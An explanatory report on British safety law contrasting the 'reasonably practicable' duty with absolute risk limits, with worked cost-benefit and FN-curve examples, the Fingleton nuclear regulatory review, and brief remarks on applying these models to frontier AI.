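# Reasonably practicable safety and absolute risk limits: how the two models work and which suits AI

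## What a feasibility-based duty and an absolute limit each require

Safety law has two basic ways of setting how safe an activity must be. A feasibility-based duty requires whoever runs a dangerous activity to reduce the danger as far as they technically or reasonably can, and then allows them to carry on. An absolute limit forbids any risk above a fixed level, or a named kind of activity, however much compliance would cost and even if nobody knows how to comply. Regulators have long applied both to factories, chemical works and nuclear power stations. Lawmakers now face the same choice over the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

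### Hazard, risk and tolerability

Much of the vocabulary comes from Great Britain, where the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates the risks that arise from work. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) defines a hazard as a thing's potential to cause harm, and a risk as the chance that the hazard will harm someone or something of value in a stated way. Water on a staircase is a hazard, to use an example from HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, and the size of the risk depends on how likely people are to slip and how badly a fall would hurt them. Any statement of risk needs both a likelihood and an effect, so "one in 100,000" means nothing without a description such as "a worker's yearly chance of dying in an accident at work". ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for writers of safety standards, also defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and *Open Problems in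 Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adopts that definition for AI.

Individual risk is the yearly chance that an activity kills a particular person, usually a hypothetical one. HSE has assessors use a "hypothetical person" in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as the person most exposed to it or someone who lives at a given spot. Assessing every real worker and neighbour separately would take far too long. Using a hypothetical person also stops an employer from lowering the calculated risk by periodically dismissing and replacing workers so that nobody stays near the hazard for long.

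Societal risk is the relation between how often accidents happen and how many people they kill. Suppose that 400 people live beside a chemical plant and each has a 1 in 4,000 risk of dying from it every year. That could mean one death about every ten years, or one accident in 4,000 years that kills all 400. The individual risk and the average number of deaths per year are the same in both cases, but HSE treats an accident with many victims as a separate problem with its own criterion. It places societal risk within a wider class of "societal concerns", meaning threats that would provoke a political response if they came true and damage public trust in the institutions responsible for protecting people.

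Residual risk is the risk left after control measures are in place. Under either model, there is nearly always some. HSE calls it a common fallacy that a properly controlled risk will produce no accidents or ill health, and tells its staff that only stopping an activity removes all of its risk.

HSE distinguishes between remaining risks that are tolerable and those that are broadly acceptable. A tolerable risk is one that society as a whole is willing to live with for certain benefits, such as jobs, cheaper goods or electricity, in the confidence that it is worth taking and properly controlled. A broadly acceptable risk is one that people would regard as trivial in their daily lives. HSE says that tolerability does not imply that everyone agrees to bear the risk, so someone who lives next to the chemical plant can consistently object to a tolerable risk. Tolerable risks also need periodic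 review, in case new knowledge or techniques allow a further reduction.

### What the law asks under each model

British statutes usually express the feasibility-based duty with the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", or SFAIRP. Risk specialists prefer "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and HSE treats the two as interchangeable except in formal legal drafting. Broadly, an employer must adopt a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE justifies qualifying the duty in this way on the grounds that absolute safety is unattainable, so nobody could fulfil an unqualified duty to provide it, and that precautions should be proportionate to the danger.

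What a feasibility-based duty requires changes as knowledge changes. When engineers develop a better control, operators have to consider it, though HSE accepts that bringing an old plant up to modern standards may cost too much for the safety it adds. Operators need stronger controls when there is evidence that a hazard is worse than people had thought, and can justify weaker ones if the evidence is that it is milder.

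An absolute limit stays fixed until the lawmaker changes it. For example, an employer must ensure that no employee receives more than the legal dose of ionising radiation at work. In *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, William Holmes, an HSE official writing in a personal capacity, contrasts this duty with those qualified by the words "reasonably practicable". He also quotes official policy that some irreducible risks are too serious to permit, "irrespective of the economic consequences". An absolute limit can also be a ban rather than a number. Regulations of 1967 banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that readily turns to vapour, which makes exposure very hard to control.

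Lawyers also use the term "absolute duty", which is broader than "absolute limit". It can describe any duty without a qualifier, including a duty to fit a particular guard to a particular machine. An employer has no excuse for breaching such a duty, but the duty doesn't set a maximum level of risk.

### One plant under both rules

The difference shows most plainly when the best practicable safety falls short of the limit. Return to the invented plant with 400 neighbours. At first each neighbour runs a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000. The operator installs gas detectors, better valves and a second containment wall, and the risk falls to 1 in 4,000. Only one further measure is known to engineers: burying the storage tanks, at a cost of £300 million, which would bring the risk down to 1 in 5,000. Across 400 people that improvement comes to

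400 × (1/4,000 − 1/5,000) = 0.02 deaths a year,

or one life saved every fifty years on average. Assume that the regulator agrees that the cost is grossly disproportionate. The plant has then reached its practicable minimum, the risk left once the operator has taken every measure short of gross disproportion.

Under a duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, a plant may run once its operator has put every reasonably practicable control in place. The operator must then maintain those controls and watch for better ones.

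Under an absolute limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the figure HSE suggests for members of the public, the same plant would have to shut. Its risk of 1 in 4,000 is two and a half times the limit, and would still be twice the limit with the tanks underground. The plant would stay shut until somebody found a safer process, regardless of the operator's diligence, the jobs lost or the value of the chemicals.

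A feasibility-based duty can be stricter than an absolute limit. Imagine a second plant, also with 400 neighbours, that already runs at a risk of 1 in 20,000 and could reduce it to 1 in 100,000 with a £50,000 alarm system. The limit of 1 in 10,000 requires nothing more of the operator, because the plant's risk is already half the permitted level. The feasibility-based duty requires the alarm, because its price is small relative to the benefit.

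Let R be a plant's actual risk, P its practicable minimum and L the limit. The feasibility-based duty requires R ≤ P, the absolute limit requires R ≤ L, and a law with both requires R to be no higher than the smaller of P and L. Where P is below L, as at the second plant, the duty is the stricter requirement and the limit has little effect. The two models conflict only where P is above L.

### Equity, utility and technology

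Each model needs a reason for drawing the line where it does. Research summarised by HSE found that health, safety and environmental regulators use three "pure" types of criteria, alone or in combination.

An equity-based criterion assumes that every individual has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice it often becomes a limit on the risk that anyone may impose on another person. If further measures cannot bring the risk below that limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits. HSE objects that such a criterion often requires basing decisions on worst-case scenarios that bear little resemblance to reality, which inflates risk estimates, alarms the public and makes safety disproportionately expensive.

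A utility-based criterion compares the benefit of a precaution, such as the number of lives it would save, with its net cost, both expressed in money. The regulator can tilt the comparison towards safety, as the British test does by making operators spend until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But the comparison sets no upper limit on risk, as the first plant shows. If every remaining precaution were expensive enough, the same reasoning would pass a plant at 1 in 400. HSE allows a greater disproportion between cost and benefit where the initial risk is larger, which reduces the problem but still sets no limit. Cost-benefit calculations also tend to leave out the view, held by some people, that certain hazards are morally unacceptable.

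Under a technology-based criterion, safety is satisfactory once the operator uses state-of-the-art controls, whatever the circumstances and often whatever the cost. In HSE's example, a furniture maker would have to keep the workshop as clean as a medicines factory just because the equipment to do so exists.

An absolute limit on individual risk rests on equity. The 400 neighbours are entitled to a risk no higher than 1 in 10,000, no matter how useful the plant is to other people. A limit can also rest on the scale of a possible disaster. HSE believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences would be too extreme, "however small the likelihood". That argument would hold even if everyone shared the risk equally.

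A feasibility-based duty is based on utility when the law requires what is *reasonably* practicable, and on technology when it requires the best available control regardless of expense. The choice between them changes the outcome for the first plant. A technology-based duty would require the operator to spend the £300 million and bury the tanks. The plant could then lawfully run at its technical minimum, the risk left after every known measure, which is 1 in 5,000. The absolute limit would still forbid that level of risk.

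### Why most regimes mix the models

HSE's tolerability of risk framework uses all three criteria. HSE draws it as a triangle, with risk increasing towards the top. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and HSE would rule out the activity unless the operator can reduce them or there are exceptional reasons to continue. In the middle region, a risk is tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Risks at the bottom are broadly acceptable, but operators must still take reasonably practicable precautions. Equity governs the top region and utility predominates below it. Technology plays a supporting part throughout, chiefly because HSE expects operators to follow established good practice whatever a risk estimate shows. HSE says that the framework and its principles have not changed and that it still relies on them. It has been reviewing its older ALARP guidelines for inspectors,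 but as of June 2025 it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

The term ALARP can be confusing because sources use it differently. Ziosi and colleagues apply it to the whole three-band scheme, including the ceiling, while HSE uses it only for the test of reasonable practicability, which has no ceiling.

A single rule can also mix the two models, and a limit that is absolute for the operator may itself have been set by weighing feasibility and effort. Under the British regulations on hazardous substances as they stood in 2001, employers had to keep exposure to certain dangerous chemicals below a "maximum exposure limit", and then reduce it as far below that limit as was reasonably practicable. The maximum was absolute for the employer, but officials had set it at the level that was reasonably practicable to achieve in the line of work where exposure was hardest to control. Similarly,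 the Health and Safety Commission, the body that HSE then advised, decided to keep the ban on 2-naphthylamine partly because alternatives existed and controlling the substance would take disproportionate effort.

The models also differ in the evidence they require. Under the feasibility-based duty, inspectors usually don't need a figure for the total risk. HSE says that in the great majority of cases they compare an operator's precautions with recognised good practice. They weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it only where good practice doesn't cover the case, as may happen with a new technology, and they sometimes use a formal cost-benefit analysis to do so. A numerical limit always requires an estimate of the risk that is reliable enough to justify closing a plant. To enforce a ban on a named activity, an inspector only has to establish that the activity is taking place.

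Frontier AI consists of the most capable AI models of the day and the systems built on them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) describes it as a possible source of major risks that are hard to anticipate or constrain fully in advance. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). This is a problem for both absolute limits and feasibility-based duties, because a regulator cannot check a numerical limit without an estimate of the risk, and a developer cannot judge which precautions are worth their cost without some idea of how much risk each one removes.

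## How to apply the "reasonably practicable" test

### Edwards and the burden of proof

The legal definition of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a coal-mining case that the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. Part of an underground roadway had collapsed and killed a miner, and the Coal Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in every mine. The court found against the Board, which needed to shore up only the roadways that were unsafe without support.

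Lord Justice Asquith described the test as a pair of scales. The mine owner puts the risk on one side and the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", on the other. The owner has a defence only if there is a gross disproportion between them, with the risk "insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". The owner must weigh the two before an accident happens. HSE still gives its staff Asquith's definition.

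The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 extended the test to nearly all work in Great Britain. Section 2 sets out an employer's duty to employees, and section 3 the duty to everyone else whom the work may endanger, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant. Breaching either duty is a crime. Section 40 reverses the usual burden of proof. An employer who claims that nothing more was reasonably practicable has to prove it on the balance of probabilities, which is difficult if they never worked out what a precaution would cost.

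### From good practice to further measures

An operator starts with relevant good practice, meaning the controls HSE has recognised as satisfying the law for that kind of hazard. HSE decides what counts after consulting employers, trade unions, suppliers and safety professionals. An operator may use another method, but has to satisfy HSE that it controls the risk at least as well.

Under *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guide for inspectors of major industrial hazards, good practice is the minimum, and the people who set it have already considered the risks and costs. But good practice often leaves gaps. For example, most guidance for onshore plants deals inadequately with risks to the public.

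The operator then lists whatever else could reduce the risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a circular on the major accident hazard regulations, phrased this step and the next as two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" HSE has withdrawn the circular, but the questions still summarise the test fairly. HSE thought an operator would have nothing left to do, short of closing the plant, in only a minority of cases. If neither the operator nor the inspectors can identify another measure that looks reasonable, HSE accepts that the risk is ALARP, whether it is large or small.

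The operator must carry out every measure on the list unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If several measures pass this test, the operator has to adopt all of them or a suitable combination, and can't pick a much cheaper option that protects people less. Many of these decisions need no arithmetic. In HSE's two extreme examples, £1 million is obviously too much to spend to spare five staff bruised knees, and obviously not too much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

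In closer cases, what the operator counts as a cost or a benefit can decide the result. HSE compares the benefit with the net cost, so the operator has to subtract any savings the measure brings, such as lower repair bills. The operator must also base the cost on a solution that is fit for purpose, without expensive extras that make the measure look unaffordable. Any risk the measure moves to someone else has to be counted too. For example, storing a chemical in drums instead of a single large tank may be safer for a plant's neighbours but more dangerous for the workers who change the drums.

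### A worked calculation

Suppose that an accident at a plant would kill ten people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. An automatic shut-off system would reduce that chance to 1 in 100,000 for the 20 years that the plant has left. The average number of deaths it would prevent is

10 × (1/10,000 − 1/100,000) × 20 = 0.018.

Economists call this 0.018 statistical lives. To compare it with the cost of the system, they multiply it by the value of a statistical life. That is the amount a government will spend on small reductions in risk, spread over many people, for each death they prevent on average. The withdrawn circular gave a value of about £1.65 million for 2008, so the benefit is

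0.018 × £1,650,000 = £29,700.

If the system costs £200,000, its cost is 6.7 times the value of its benefit. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, which only compares benefits with costs. Under the "reasonably practicable" test, the operator must also consider how many times larger than the benefit the cost must be to count as grossly disproportionate. At a factor of 10, the operator must spend up to £297,000, so the law requires the system. At a factor of 2, the operator must spend only up to £59,400, so the law does not require it.

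HSE has never defined "gross" with a single number. The withdrawn circular used a minimum factor of 1 and reported a suggested maximum of 10, but did not establish how the factor should rise between them. The guide for inspectors of major hazards, which carried no withdrawal notice in December 2025, sets the factor at 1 or more, and possibly 2 or more, where a risk is close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary with unacceptable risk. Inspectors use their professional judgement between these two points.

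The right factor for the shut-off system therefore depends on who the ten people are. If they are neighbours who would certainly die in the accident, each has a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. That is the most HSE would normally tolerate for a member of the public, so the factor is at least 10 and the operator must install the system. If the victims would instead be whichever ten people were on the site at the time, out of a thousand visitors who each spend 1% of the year there, each visitor's yearly risk is only one in a million, which HSE regards as broadly acceptable. The average number of deaths is the same, but a factor of 1 or 2 would now apply and the operator could refuse to install the system. The operator might still have to install it because of societal risk, which HSE's inspectors consider separately, and they require a measure if either kind of risk justifies it.

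The value of a statistical life has risen since 2008. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) indirectly indicates the current figure. The builders of HS2, a high-speed railway, spent £100 million on a tunnel to protect about 300 bats, or some £333,000 per bat. The review puts the amount per bat at a sixth of the Treasury's value for a human life, which implies a value of about £2 million. HSE's guide for inspectors still gives about £1 million. The choice of figure affects the example.

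| Value of a statistical life | Benefit of the system | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|
| £1 million (guide for inspectors) | £18,000 | 11.1 |
| £1.65 million (2008) | £29,700 | 6.7 |
| £2 million (approximate current value) | £36,000 | 5.6 |

At £1 million the ratio is just over 10, so the operator could argue against installing the system even where neighbours' risk is at the limit, but that argument fails at the current value.

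Savings to the operator can make a similar difference. If the accident would also destroy £50 million of equipment, the system would save the operator an average of £90,000 over the 20 years. That reduces the net cost to £110,000, which is 3.7 times the 2008 benefit.

An error in the estimated accident frequency can change the result far more than either adjustment. HSE warns that such estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If accidents are ten times as likely as the operator thinks, both with and without the system, the benefit at the 2008 value is £297,000, which exceeds the system's cost. If they are ten times less likely, the system costs 67 times its benefit and few inspectors would insist on it. HSE therefore treats a cost-benefit analysis as only one consideration in the decision. Where the uncertainty is large, or the worst accident would kill many people, it expects operators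 to adopt measures that look reasonable at first sight.

### Two challenges in court

In *Commission v United Kingdom* (case C-127/05), the European Commission argued that the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" breached EU law. A 1989 directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health in every aspect of their work. Member states may excuse employers only for unforeseeable circumstances beyond their control, or for exceptional events whose consequences they could not have avoided with all due care. The Commission read this to mean that employers were responsible for any other harm at work, however much it would have cost to prevent.

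The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in June 2007. It held that the directive creates a general duty of safety but does not require employers to be liable regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not proved that the British wording failed to meet the directive's requirements. Britain could therefore keep the test, but the court did not endorse gross disproportion as the right way to apply it.

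A British judge later questioned the gross disproportion part of the test. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court decided *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group*, in which knitting workers sued over hearing damage from factory noise. The Factories Act 1961 required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable, and a majority of the court allowed the employers to rely on the official noise guidance of the time. Lord Mance, one of the majority, also called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". In his view, an employer only had to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable.

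According to Fingleton, lawyers disagree about whether the remark binds other courts, and courts in some older cases asked only whether a precaution was disproportionate, without the word "gross". If the law required only an even balance of costs and benefits, the operator in the worked example would never have to spend more than £29,700, even where neighbours were at the limit. With a disproportion factor of 10, the maximum is £297,000. In its explanation of the test, last updated in April 2023, HSE still requires the disproportion to be gross.

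### Using the calculation to remove safeguards

An operator can use the same arithmetic to argue for removing a safeguard, which safety engineers call "reverse ALARP". Suppose the shut-off system is already in place and costs £5,000 a year to run, or £100,000 over 20 years. That is 3.4 times the £29,700 benefit. The operator argues that the neighbours' risk, now only 1 in 100,000, is low enough to justify a factor of 2, and concludes that it may switch the system off.

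The mistake is in the choice of factor. The risk is low only because the system is running. Without it, the neighbours' risk would return to 1 in 10,000, where a factor of at least 10 applies and the operator must pay the £100,000. The operator therefore has to start from the risk without the safeguard, whether deciding to install it or remove it.

HSE tells its inspectors to make sure operators judge all the options for a hazard against the same baseline. It says that relaxing controls should be exceptional, though it might agree if far fewer people were now at risk. Operators must also follow good practice, even if their calculations would justify doing less.

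### Over-compliance and the Nuclear Regulatory Review

Operators and inspectors can also apply the test too strictly. HSE warns its staff that a very high standard does not become the legal one just because a few employers have adopted it. An employer who has chosen to exceed the legal standard may later drop back to it.

The fullest account of over-compliance in Britain concerns nuclear power. In February 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a taskforce to review nuclear regulation, led by John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading. The Nuclear Regulatory Review, published that November, made 47 recommendations. Fingleton calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and attributes much of the cost to regulation. The report also criticises government indecision and a lack of competition in the industry, which gives companies little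 reason to control costs.

The taskforce concluded that operators and regulators applying ALARP had come to concentrate on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable". When the designers of a new plant add a control, inspectors may come to expect it elsewhere as good practice, and the next designer often finds it easier to comply than to argue. Standards then rise even though nobody has found that the risk is greater. Operators find this harder to resist because most defend their decisions with qualitative arguments and rarely put figures on the costs and benefits. One company told the taskforce that it had avoided a modular building method that could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it expected the regulator to dislike it, but the regulator said nobody had asked.

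Numerical targets can have the same effect. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees nuclear sites, has a target for the radiation dose that a site gives to anyone outside it in normal operation. It starts from a yearly risk of death of one in a million, HSE's figure for a broadly acceptable risk. It then assumes that the risk of a fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, by 5% per sievert, however small the dose. The target is therefore

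0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year.

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. The legal limit for members of the public is 1 millisievert a year. ONR lowered some of its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed. Defenders of the targets say that inspectors use them only to decide when to stop looking for improvements. The taskforce replied that both inspectors and operators treat them as goals.

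Two of the report's examples come from the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a proven foreign design that went through British assessment. Its spent fuel pool was on an upper deck, as is normal for that type of reactor. Some inspectors objected. They cited the 30-centimetre lifting limit from Sizewell B as good practice, though that British reactor has a fundamentally different design. One alternative was a 230-metre ramp, which would have required redesigning the whole site. ONR eventually accepted the original layout, after considerable delay and expense.

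The designers also added expensive air filters, which reduced the dose from emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If that means the limit for the public, each person's yearly risk of death fell by about 1 in 200 million. At £2 million per statistical life, that reduction is worth one penny a year for each person exposed. Even with a factor of 10, the law would require the designers to spend only ten pence per person a year.

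The best-known figure in the report is the £700 million that the developers of Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in Somerset, have spent on designing and installing three systems to protect fish. Modelling by the energy company EDF suggests that the systems will save about one salmon every twelve years, along with up to 528 twaite shad a year and smaller numbers of other fish. But this money, like the cost of the HS2 bat tunnel, was spent to satisfy the law on protected habitats. Under that law, an assessment must remove all reasonable scientific doubt about harm to a protected site, and courts allow little or no exception for trivial effects. This standard is stricter than reasonable practicability, so neither case is good evidence against ALARP.

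An £8.5 million example had a different cause. At Winfrith, a disused reactor site in Dorset, the operator had spent four years removing asbestos under an approved plan when responsibility passed to a different regulator. Approval was withdrawn until the operator obtained a second asbestos licence, even though its contractor already had one. The work was done in the same way as before but took a year longer.

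The taskforce also describes a case where the existing test worked. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's nuclear warheads, argued for simpler earthquake protection at a new facility. The regulator agreed, which saved about £94 million and nine months.

These examples show people applying the test badly more than a fault in the test. The taskforce itself calls the alternatives to the reactor's fuel pool grossly disproportionate, so the existing law did not require them. Better cost estimates and more willingness to argue would have helped in that case without changing the law.

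The taskforce nevertheless wanted to change it. It recommended that ministers define tolerable risk for the nuclear industry and direct regulators to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless there were strong reasons not to (recommendation 6). Regulators would revise their numerical targets and stop operators from reading guidance as a list of requirements (recommendation 7). Gross disproportion would give way to a test of what is proportionate, which would take account of the hazard, the number of people it might harm, the cost of the measure and whether the measure "might prevent a desirable activity from taking place" (recommendation 8).

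That last factor would change the test considerably. At present, having a useful product doesn't lighten an operator's duty. Under the new wording, a nuclear company could argue that a costly precaution might stop a power station that would reduce carbon emissions. The taskforce estimates that one of Hinkley Point C's two reactors could avoid 4.8 million tonnes a year by replacing gas. There is a case for counting such benefits, since the alternatives to nuclear power also harm people. But people living near the station would bear the extra risk for benefits that go to everyone.

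The report's evidence is hard to check. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex complain that the taskforce criticises current practice on ALARP without making its evidence readily available. The report does leave out references for its case studies, and the taskforce says this was needed for candour and privacy. Stirling and Johnstone also object that the taskforce took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given and never compared nuclear with other sources of energy. That is a serious gap if regulators are to count the benefits of nuclear power, because those benefits depend on what would replace it.

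### The government's response

The UK government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle and published its plans in *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026). But it promised to define "gross disproportion" in legislation, whereas the taskforce wanted to replace the term. It also promised to maintain the present level of protection for workers and the public, and to leave the legal dose limits unchanged. The paper misstates the existing law by saying that operators must take a precaution unless its *benefit* is grossly disproportionate to its cost, when the test is whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Legislation with the same error would excuse operators from the precautions that do the most good for the money.

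A definition could make the law stricter or weaker, depending on the number or wording ministers choose. A fixed factor of 10 would be stricter than current practice for small risks, and a fixed factor of 2 would be weaker for large ones. A definition that kept the present range would mainly help operators predict what inspectors will ask for.

The government also plans to let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security in its decisions. 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* sees a danger to the independence of regulators, who are meant to make safety decisions at arm's length from ministers. It adds that describing caution as inefficiency may change the baseline regulators use to judge what is proportionate, even if their legal duties stay the same. The general secretary of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament objects more broadly, arguing in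 Salisbury CND's *Sophie Bolt (CND)* (2026) that the current rules exist because nuclear power is inherently dangerous, and that cutting them will make it more so. From the other side, Policy Exchange's *Realising the Fingleton Review* doubts that regulatory change will produce new power stations without reforms to financing, skills and supply chains.

A US proposal goes further than the British plans. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission intends to drop its 50-year-old requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable.

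British regulators have moved faster than ministers on some points. ONR has published new guidance on safety cases, the documents in which operators set out their hazards and controls, and has set up a group to settle disagreements between regulators earlier, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). It has also reminded inspectors, in a published policy, that good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. From July to September it consulted on revising its main principles for assessing safety, and the final version is expected in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

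The legal definitions have taken longer. The government had asked an expert panel to clarify the categories of risk by June 2026, and planned to consult on gross disproportion by the summer and finish any changes by the end of the year. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. At the end of September, the work on risk definitions was more than 90 days late. *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reports that in November the government still aimed to complete the whole programme by the end of 2027.

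## How to set an upper limit of tolerable risk and check against it

### From Sizewell B to a general framework

Britain's numerical limits grew out of a public inquiry in the 1980s into the proposal to build Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who held the inquiry, asked HSE in his report to publish guidelines on how much risk workers and the public should have to tolerate from nuclear power. He argued that public opinion "should underlie the evaluation of risk". Until then, officials had mostly left such questions to experts. Some experts thought the figures too uncertain for most people to grasp, and others expected a public discussion to provoke objections to things that did not really bother anyone.

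The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which compared nuclear risks with everyday ones and proposed limits. Michael Barnes examined it at his inquiry into an earlier plan for Hinkley Point C, and HSE published a revised edition in 1992. In 2001 HSE extended the framework from nuclear power to all the hazards it regulates. Tolerability is still central to ONR's decisions on nuclear sites.

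The figures are policy rather than law, so an operator does not commit an offence merely by exceeding one. HSE calls them guidelines "to be interpreted with commonsense" and may adapt them to public concerns. By contrast, HSE says an employer must comply with the legal limits on radiation doses "even if to do so would put the employer out of business".

### The figures for individual risk

HSE based its limit for workers on the most dangerous large occupations. It found that the highest yearly risk of death that any substantial group of workers ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000, in jobs such as coalface work, roofing and offshore oil work. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers ran a higher risk. HSE therefore made 1 in 1,000 a year the limit for anyone who does a job for a large part of a working life. A worker who faces that risk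 for 40 years has about a 4% chance of dying from the job.

Lewis (2007), in *Risk Criteria*, considers this limit lenient for the oil and chemical industries. A hobbyist would have to make 116 hang-gliding flights or 200 scuba dives in a year to run the same risk. Even in construction, accidents killed only about 1 in 21,000 workers in 1999/2000, according to HSE, though that average includes trades much safer than roofing.

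HSE's method treats the risks workers already run as evidence of what they should have to tolerate, but a roofer with no other offer of work has hardly consented to the danger. Barnes suggested a stricter figure, an average risk of no more than 1 in 5,000 across a nuclear plant's workforce. HSE declined to make this a limit because the average depends on who is counted. An operator could lower it by including staff who never work with radiation.

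For members of the public, HSE set the limit at 1 in 10,000 a year from any single large plant. It decided that this limit should be at least ten times lower than the one for workers, because workers know about the risk and have some choice about running it, while neighbours have no such choice and some are especially vulnerable. HSE did not derive the factor of ten from anything. It pointed out that 1 in 10,000 was also the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident, at a time when more than 5,000 people a year died on British roads. About 1,600 a year die now, which makes the average risk roughly 1 in 40,000, but the limit has not changed.

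Barnes wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for Hinkley Point C. HSE kept its general limit but adopted his figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, because modern designs could achieve it. Unlike the general limit, this stricter benchmark therefore depends on what is feasible.

The boundary of broadly acceptable risk is one in a million a year for both workers and the public. People run about the same risk of electrocution at home, and HSE observed that it does not worry them or change how they behave. The boundary is also far below a person's total risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. HSE also points to the benefits of electricity, because supplying it kills a few people every year but saves many more. ONR (2026) has proposed a less strict boundary for its own inspectors. They would normally stop asking for improvements once a site gave people outside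 it no more than 0.1 millisieverts a year, instead of 0.02. At the risk of 5% per sievert that underlies the present target, 0.1 millisieverts a year is an annual risk of 1 in 200,000.

### Canvey Island and accidents with many victims

The British limit on societal risk comes from a political decision about one place. Canvey Island, on the Thames estuary, has oil, gas and chemical installations close to housing. HSE studied them, required improvements, and then estimated the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable.

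HSE compared this with the Thames Barrier, whose designers had to keep the chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE inferred that where society has little choice but to accept a major risk, it wants the disaster to happen less often than once in 1,000 years and, if possible, less often than once in 5,000. Where people can choose whether to have the hazard, as with nuclear power, they might reasonably demand a lower risk.

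In 2001 HSE turned the Canvey decision into a criterion for any major industrial site. Under that criterion, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

This is a weak basis for a general limit. The ministers were deciding about plants that already existed and would have been expensive to close, so their decision was partly about feasibility. The number of deaths is also open to question. An official study of the transport of dangerous goods, which HSE describes, took the Canvey limit to be 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000, which allowed ten times as many deaths at the same frequency. HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, and the same objection applies to using it for AI.

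### How a frequency-number curve works

A limit for 50 deaths does not set how often an accident may kill 5 people or 500. To cover other death tolls, engineers use a frequency-number curve, or FN-curve, which shows how often accidents kill *at least* N people, for every value of N. To draw one, they list the possible accidents at a site and estimate the frequency and death toll of each. For each N, they add up the frequencies of all accidents that would kill N or more people. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten.

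The limit is a line on the same graph. With a slope of minus one, an accident with ten times as many victims must be ten times as rare. HSE's withdrawn circular on major hazards drew such a line through the Canvey point, which gives

F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N.

For 500 deaths, the limit is 0.01/500, or 1 in 50,000 a year.

Suppose that a plant could have three accidents. A fire would kill 5 people and has a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year, an explosion would kill 50 (1 in 10,000), and a toxic cloud would kill 500 (1 in 40,000). The frequency of accidents that kill at least 50 is

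1/10,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/8,000.

| Deaths | Plant's frequency per year | Limit with slope −1 | Limit with slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1 in 889 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 or more | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

The plant meets HSE's published criterion for 50 deaths. It fails the limit for 500 deaths, narrowly if the limit line has a slope of minus one and by a factor of more than twelve if the slope is minus two.

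The slope expresses a value judgement. A slope of minus one adds no extra aversion to large disasters, whereas under a steeper one, a single accident with 500 victims counts as worse than ten accidents with 50 each. The withdrawn HSE circular noted that researchers had questioned building such aversion into the mathematics. The circular put the boundary of broadly acceptable societal risk a hundred times below the upper line, or 1 in 500,000 for 50 deaths.

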